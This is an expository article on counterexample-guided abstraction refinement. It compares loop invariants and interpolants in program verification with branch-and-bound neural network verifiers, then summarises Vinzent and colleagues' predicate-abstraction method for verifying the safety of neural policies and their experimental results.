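A true statement about the program may not be an inductive invariant. For example, "if x = 0 and i = j, then y = 0" restates the assertion for the start of each pass, and it's true every time the program gets there. But it also holds in a state the program never enters, with i = j, x = 1 and y = 5, and one more pass from that state leads to x = 0 and y = 4, where it's false.

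Each layer of a neural network runs once, so the bounds on its neurons only have to follow from the bounds on the layers before it. Unlike a loop invariant, they don't have to stay true through repeated execution. These bounds correspond to what Rümmer calls intermediate assertions, which hold at one point of an execution path and are easier to find than invariants.

A program verifier can also look for the invariant directly. In *Path Invariants*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues treat a spurious counterexample as a small program that may contain loops, rather than as a single path, so one refinement can rule out executions of any length.

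### A proof or a score

An interpolant comes from a proof that the path is impossible, so adding its predicates always removes that path. Most network methods instead score neurons by numerical gaps at one input, and refining the neuron with the highest score may not exclude that input.

Some network verifiers do use logical refutations. PICID derives clauses from Farkas multipliers, and Link's star-set method can use unsatisfiable cores to find the neuron responsible. Farkas multipliers can also produce interpolants for linear arithmetic. The solver multiplies only the constraints before a chosen point by their multipliers and adds the results.

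In the program above, subtracting the equations for x from those for y gives

y₂ − x₂ = y₁ − x₁ = j − i.

This contradicts y₂ ≠ 0 when x₂ = 0 and i = j. The formula y − x = j − i is also an inductive invariant, so a solver that found this proof would have finished after one refinement. A different proof of the same contradiction led to the endless sequence of constants. Refinement based on a proof is therefore guaranteed to eliminate the path, but the new predicates may still lead to endless refinement.

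A good predicate can exclude infinitely many paths because it applies on every path the program can take. A case split in a neural network verifier replaces one problem with two, and facts derived in one branch usually don't help in the other, with learned clauses the main exception. Refinement loops that merge neurons avoid this doubling because there is always just one network to check, but most repeat the whole search after each refinement.

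Each new predicate can double the number of groups, and Jhala and McMillan describe predicate abstraction as exponential or worse in the number of predicates. Many newer tools therefore build only the groups they encounter during the search, a technique called lazy abstraction.

### Is branch and bound a form of CEGAR?

Li and colleagues argue that branch and bound *should* be reformulated as a CEGAR loop, which implies that the usual version isn't one already. Three conditions seem necessary for the label to fit:

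1. The verifier works on an over-approximation.
2. When it can't prove the property there, it obtains a candidate counterexample and tests it on the real network.
3. If the candidate is spurious, it determines what the verifier refines.

Plain enumeration of the phases fails the first condition because it uses no approximation. DeepAbstract also fails it, because its smaller network can have a lower output than the original. All the methods in the table meet this condition.

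| Method | Tests a candidate | Uses it to choose the refinement |
|---|---|---|
| CEGAR-NN, NARv | yes | yes |
| Link's star sets | yes | yes |
| DRG-BaB, PEREGRiNN | yes | yes |
| Reluplex, Marabou with DeepSoI | yes | partly, through records of many candidates |
| branch and bound with BaBSR or FSB | yes | no |
| AR⁴, Cnn-Abs | yes | no |
| Planet | only once every phase is fixed | no |

Ordinary branch and bound therefore fails only the third condition. As Fukuda and colleagues describe it, a false alarm triggers a split, but a preset rule chooses which ReLU to split. Pulina and Tacchella's term "counterexample-triggered" fits this method well. It also fits AR⁴ and Cnn-Abs, even though they are presented as abstraction-refinement methods and branch and bound usually isn't.

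Branch and bound refines each branch separately, while the program loop improves a single abstraction. This difference doesn't rule out branch and bound as a form of CEGAR, because some program verifiers also refine locally. Rümmer describes one called Impact, which generates new predicates for each path and doesn't store them for reuse.

The third condition matters more for programs than for networks. A program verifier has infinitely many possible predicates and needs some way to find the useful ones. Jhala and McMillan point out that trying them all in order would eventually succeed but would be too slow to be practical. A network verifier already has a complete list of unstable neurons, so using the counterexample affects only the speed of the search, and describing branch and bound as CEGAR adds nothing to its guarantees.

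### When a network controls a system

Most network queries concern a single decision, such as whether an ACAS Xu network advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification and describes it as the most mature kind, though it ignores what happens after the decision. When a network chooses a series of actions, individually reasonable decisions might still lead to an unsafe state. The verifier then has to consider paths, as in program verification, but with the network choosing each action.

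Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, combine both kinds of refinement to handle this case. They study systems whose states are described by bounded integers. A ReLU network, called the policy, scores every action and selects the one with the highest score. An action may have several possible outcomes. They check whether the policy can ever lead from an allowed starting state to an unsafe one.

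Their verifier groups states by predicates, as abstraction refinement does for programs, but it connects two groups by an action only if the policy would choose that action in some state in the first group and the action can lead from that state to the second group. Each check involves one decision, so the solver needs only one copy of the network. Bounded model checking, which searches for an error within a fixed number of steps, needs a copy for every step.

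Adding predicates makes each group smaller, so each check is easier because the solver analyses the network over a narrower range of inputs, but there are far more groups to check. In an earlier version that required people to supply the predicates, the total time was lowest with an intermediate number of them and could become unmanageable with too few or too many. The 2023 version starts with no predicates and finds its own.

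### Two ways for a path to be false

An abstract path to an unsafe state can be spurious because the actions on it can't follow one another in the real system. It can also be spurious because they could, but the policy would choose a different action along the way. Vinzent and colleagues check for these two causes separately:

1. Ignoring the policy, the solver Z3 checks whether the sequence of actions is possible from an allowed starting state. If it isn't, the verifier adds predicates that track the violated condition back along the path.
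2. If the sequence is possible, Z3 returns one concrete path to an unsafe state. The verifier runs the policy on each state of that path.
3. If the policy chooses the required action every time, the path is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier refines at the first state where the policy chooses differently.

The verifier runs the policy instead of making a much harder solver call, which would need a copy of the network for every step to determine whether *any* path with these actions is genuine. This quick test can miss a genuine path, because the policy might take the same actions from another starting state. As with a single network input, a failed test rules out only the path that the verifier tried.

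The loop still always ends with the correct answer. Every refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, and the number of states is finite. A missed counterexample stays in the abstraction until a later round finds it.

Suppose the state is one whole number v from 0 to 9 and the policy chooses "go" whenever v is at least 4. All ten states are in one group, and the abstract path requires "go". Z3 returns a path through v = 2, where the policy doesn't choose "go". The abstraction allowed this step because the policy chooses "go" in another state in the group, such as v = 7, which is called the witness.

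*Witness splitting* adds the predicate v < 7, which separates the two states. The true boundary is at 4, so 4, 5 and 6 are still grouped with 2, and the verifier may have to split that group again. *Concretization exclusion* instead adds the predicates v ≤ 1 and v ≥ 3, which together separate v = 2 from every other state. In both cases, the verifier also tracks the new predicates back to the start of the path.

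### What the experiments showed

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies on planning problems. In Blocksworld, the policy moves blocks without leaving too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles while avoiding certain positions, and in Transport, it delivers packages by truck across a bridge with limited capacity. Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. For comparison, the researchers also encoded the same problems for nuXmv, a general model checker with several search methods. Every run was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

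| Method | Proved safe | Unsafe path found |
|---|---|---|
| witness splitting | 14 | 6 |
| concretization exclusion | 11 | 6 |
| nuXmv, simple bounded model checking | 0 | 6 |
| nuXmv, cone of influence | 0 | 6 |
| nuXmv, bounded model checking | 0 | 5 |
| nuXmv, implicit predicate abstraction | 0 | 1 |
| nuXmv, explicit predicate abstraction | 0 | 0 |
| nuXmv, IC3 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary bounded model checking can't prove safety. The other nuXmv methods can in principle, but none of them did. The results for its two forms of predicate abstraction are especially relevant because a verifier could treat "the policy chooses this action" as another condition in a program and use standard CEGAR. But every ReLU adds a choice between two cases, and standard tools aren't built to handle so many choices.

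Neither approach was consistently faster on the six unsafe policies. The best nuXmv method was about 10 to 22 times as fast as witness splitting on three of them, while witness splitting was about 11 to 190 times as fast on the other three, all Transport policies. All six unsafe paths were at most four steps long, so the results don't show how either approach performs on errors that take many steps to develop.

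Much of the speed came from the verifier's search for abstract paths, which first explored the groups whose predicates best matched the unsafe condition. Without this ordering, witness splitting solved seven fewer problems, and one Blocksworld query took eight hours instead of under three minutes.

In the 14 successful safety proofs, only about a quarter of the rounds refined the abstraction because the policy had chosen a different action. Most of the others dealt with action sequences that were impossible whatever the policy did. In Transport, by contrast, the policy accounted for 25 of 29 rounds, probably because the verifier needed several attempts to find the right starting state.

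The largest of these networks has 128 hidden neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network. The hardest safety proof took 11.7 of the 12 hours allowed, and seven policies remained undecided. Witness splitting also adds a predicate for every variable that differs between the two states, even if that variable doesn't affect the policy's choice.

Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to choose these predicates more carefully. Starting from the witness, they used a network solver to find variables that could move some way towards the other state without changing the policy's decision. They then split only on the remaining variables. This sometimes made the verifier faster, but no version was clearly best.

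The verifier now finds predicates automatically, which removes what *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) considers the most important limitation of the 2022 version. It still needs the network's weights and a formal model of the system the policy controls, so a proof of safety depends on that model including everything each action can do.
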